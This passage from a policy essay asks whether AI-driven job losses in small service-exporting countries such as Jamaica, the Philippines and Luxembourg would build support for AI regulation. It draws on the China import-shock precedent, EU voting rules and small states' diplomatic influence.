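|---|---|
| Investment and support for adoption | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation for losses | 2.3% |

The radical left was the only group that mainly called for regulation. Radical-right parties, which often win votes from workers whom automation threatens, mostly described AI as an opportunity, as the mainstream right did. Parties in government were also more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, so ministers in a service-exporting country may be the last to ask for restrictions. Still, the 21.8% is a substantial minority, much larger than the share for compensation, and it shows that politicians who see AI as a threat to workers tend to propose rules.

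Anger about lost work may also turn into distrust of politics in general. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. About three quarters of workers valued their job mainly for something other than pay, such as purpose, company or status. Among these workers, expecting AI to harm jobs in their industry was associated with the steepest rise in the belief that the political system is "rigged". People who believe this may also distrust a new regulator. The survey shows a correlation, so the distrust may have come first.

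Organising is especially hard in an outsourcing industry because many workers leave within a year or two, and their employers are often foreign companies that can move the work. Worker groups do exist, such as BIEN Pilipinas in the Philippines.

### The precedent of Chinese imports

Competition from Chinese factories is the best-studied case of a concentrated economic loss that changed politics. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and American towns that made competing goods lost jobs and tax revenue. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) measured how much Chinese competition had grown in each area's industries, weighting each industry by how many local people it had employed. It counted only the growth that came from China's increased ability to export, to keep changes in American demand from distorting the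 results.

People in the areas hit hardest watched more Fox News, a right-leaning channel, and gave more money to candidates at both political extremes. They also became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress, usually a conservative one. The Republican share of all congressional votes barely rose, and in some years it fell, because the party gained mainly in closely contested districts. Feigenbaum and Hall found that members of Congress from these areas also became more willing to vote for protectionist bills.

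In 2018–19, the United States raised its average tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1% to 21.0%. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026) found that by 2023 the areas whose industries the tariffs protected had gained neither jobs nor earnings, and their residents did not report better income growth. But more residents identified as Republicans and voted for Donald Trump in 2020 and 2024. These Republican gains were largest in the areas that Chinese imports had hurt most.

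This precedent partly supports the argument about AI. Concentrated job losses changed votes and then national policy, and voters rewarded a politician who confronted the apparent culprit even though doing so did not bring back their jobs. A politician who confronts AI companies might win votes in the same way. But the main policy response came 17 years after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

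An economic shock can also weaken support for international agreements just when an exporter needs them. American voters asked for tariffs, and British regions more exposed to Chinese imports voted more strongly to leave the European Union, as Autor, Dorn and colleagues note.

The comparison with American factory workers fails mainly because of where the market was lost. The factory workers lost sales at home to Chinese goods, which their own government could tax at the border. Call-centre workers in Kingston lose sales in Canada, where Jamaica cannot impose tariffs. Chinese goods were also obviously foreign, while a client that adopts AI may announce only that it is cutting costs. Borwein and colleagues found that offshoring leads people to support candidates who promise to protect workers, but that automation and AI do not have the same effect.

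The third difference is that AI can make an exporter's workers more productive, whereas import competition offered little to the factory workers it threatened. Where the export industry is still growing, as in the Philippines, the people in it have as much reason to want cheaper AI as to fear it.

### What exposed places have asked for

Haas reports from a summer 2025 survey that workers in Luxembourg's most exposed occupations are more likely than others to see AI as an opportunity, as are the youngest and the best educated. In 2026, the Advisory Board on AI in Finance, which the finance minister had set up, recommended simpler EU digital rules, national laws that favour innovation, and subsidised training.

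The board also proposed certifying AI agents and perhaps creating a registry to identify them. A finance centre could earn money from both forms of AI governance, much as Luxembourg already does from authorising funds. Small states may therefore support some rules because they expect to sell compliance services, whether or not AI has eliminated any of their jobs.

Ireland courts the companies that build AI, and its government has prepared for losses mainly by saving part of its corporation tax.

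The Philippine and Indian governments have opposed American limits on foreign call centres, understandably, since these limits threaten the industry more immediately than AI does. But the bill that the Philippine government is opposing also includes a right to speak to a human, one of the few proposed rules that would slow the automation of customer support.

In Jamaica, which has lost the largest share of its jobs, people have mostly asked for funded training, promotion and better incentives for investors. The clearest demand for rules on AI comes from the trade unions' research institute in Uruguay, which wants advance notice when employers introduce AI and a temporary halt to layoffs. Uruguay's job losses so far are much smaller than Jamaica's, and its unions were responding to what they expect AI to do.

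These positions are evidence against the fourth step. The governments mostly want training, investment and open markets, and the place with the biggest losses has not asked for rules on AI. Their positions could change if the cause of the losses became clearer, because a government that blames high costs for the loss of its clients has no reason to regulate AI.

### Why a small state may still want international rules

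Even without job losses, a small state has two reasons to favour international rules. It cannot bargain alone with a global AI company, and if it taxed AI agents by itself, its exporters would probably lose clients to a neighbouring country. A tax adopted by twenty service-exporting countries would be harder to avoid, though none of them could tax an agent that a foreign client runs at home.

Small service-exporting economies also depend on AI that another government can cut off. In June 2026 a US export-control order required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). A support centre in Manila that relied on one of these models would have lost its main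 tool overnight, and its clients might have switched to human agents elsewhere.

An agreement guaranteeing access to foreign AI models would address that risk, but it may conflict with safety rules. Governments worried about misuse of powerful models may want to be able to cut off foreign users, while service exporters want them to give up that power or at least use it predictably.

Small states have begun to organise around these interests. The Forum of Small States, which Singapore helped found in 1992, has 108 member countries, and in 2022 it added a Digital Forum for technology policy. IMDA, Singapore's digital development agency, worked with Rwanda's technology ministry to compile the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which collects members' experience with AI.

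Members reported four main difficulties: too little money, small home markets that give them little voice, limited data and a shortage of experts. They also worried that international discussions might overlook their circumstances. They did not list job losses, but the playbook dates from September 2024, when Jamaica's industry had only just begun to shrink. Still, it describes countries that wanted more AI and better access to it.

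According to the UN Development Programme's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), which draws on its work with eleven countries and territories, many of the most important questions about AI are settled in practice in procurement offices and vendor contracts. This suggests that small states could take the modest step of agreeing on standard terms for buying AI, such as a notice period before a supplier withdraws a model, without waiting for a treaty. Those terms would cover government purchases, and private exporters could copy them.

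### How much influence small states have

Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and more than half of the 193 members belong to the Forum of Small States. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed to create a 40-person scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can bind a government or a company. The panel could still help exporters by gathering evidence that no country has published, such as how many human agents clients employ in each country before and after adopting AI.

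In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a narrower route, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Of the exporters studied here, only India has its own seat in the G20, though Ireland and Luxembourg take part through the EU. The compact's published aims mostly concern safety and control, so a country mainly worried about lost export income would have to argue for adding that issue.

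Ireland and Luxembourg have more formal power than the others because they help to write EU law. Most EU laws, including the AI Act, need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. Ireland has about 1.2% of that population and Luxembourg about 0.15%, so neither can do much without allies. Ireland has chaired most meetings of the member states' ministers since July 2026, but its turn ends on 31 December, and the chair is expected to act as a neutral broker.

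Tax is different because EU tax laws need every member state's agreement, so either country could block a European tax on AI agents by itself. Ireland was one of a few countries whose opposition stopped an EU tax on digital services in 2019, and it now has more technology revenue to protect. The two small exporters with the strongest votes could therefore use them most effectively to block AI taxes, one of the four kinds of AI governance.

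Singapore's influence comes from other countries' trust. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that the United States and China cannot easily verify each other's AI systems, so capable countries in between, such as Singapore, India and South Korea, can help by testing and certifying systems and translating between rival rules. These countries can also delay commitments and side with each power on different issues. This plausibly explains how a small state gains a hearing, but the role suits neutral countries, and a country demanding compensation for lost jobs would no longer be neutral.

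The Philippines, Jamaica, Uruguay and Costa Rica have much less influence than Europe, Japan and South Korea, which, as Brookings points out, supply machines and materials that American chip companies need. Countries that export call-center work or code have nothing comparable to withhold. The Philippines and Uruguay also have a lot to lose, because their service industries depend mainly on American clients.

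Washington may also discourage small states from joining other groups. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft warned that membership of Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Reuters, which obtained the draft, could not establish whether the department would send it.

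### The best case on each side

The best argument that economic shocks would build support for AI governance is that the public already wants rules but has lacked urgency, which the visible collapse of an export industry could create. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that American voters in June 2026 preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative they were offered, though the institute campaigns for such standards. Much of the American anger over Chinese imports turned into support for tariffs. Tariffs cannot help an exporter, so voters in an exporting country may turn to AI rules more readily than Americans did.

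Exporters could also earn more because of AI rules that other countries adopt for their own reasons. In the earlier example, AI resolved a call for $0.50, which limited the price of an hour of human work to $5. If a client's country required human back-up and independent checks that added $0.10 to the cost of each AI call, the limit would rise to $6. An exporting country's government that understood this would have an economic reason to support strict AI rules in client countries.

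The best argument that economic shocks would not build support for AI governance is that the exporting country's own firms need AI to survive. A Philippine contact centre that cannot use the best tools will lose work to one in Colombia that can, so the employer and many of its workers will oppose any rule that applies only at home. Governments are also competing for AI investment, and the people most likely to lose out are young workers who were never hired. When anger does build up, experience with Chinese imports suggests that it may benefit politicians who promise to confront foreigners rather than those who negotiate with them.

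The second case is stronger for safety rules, because a lost call-centre contract has little to do with the testing of AI models. It is weaker for taxes and the sharing of gains, because the people who lose out have a direct interest in these and the video experiment found that workers respond. A good test would come if a large client said publicly that AI had replaced its agents in one small country. If that country's government then asked only for training money and new investors, as Jamaica's has so far, the shock would have failed to build support for AI governance even though its cause was clear.
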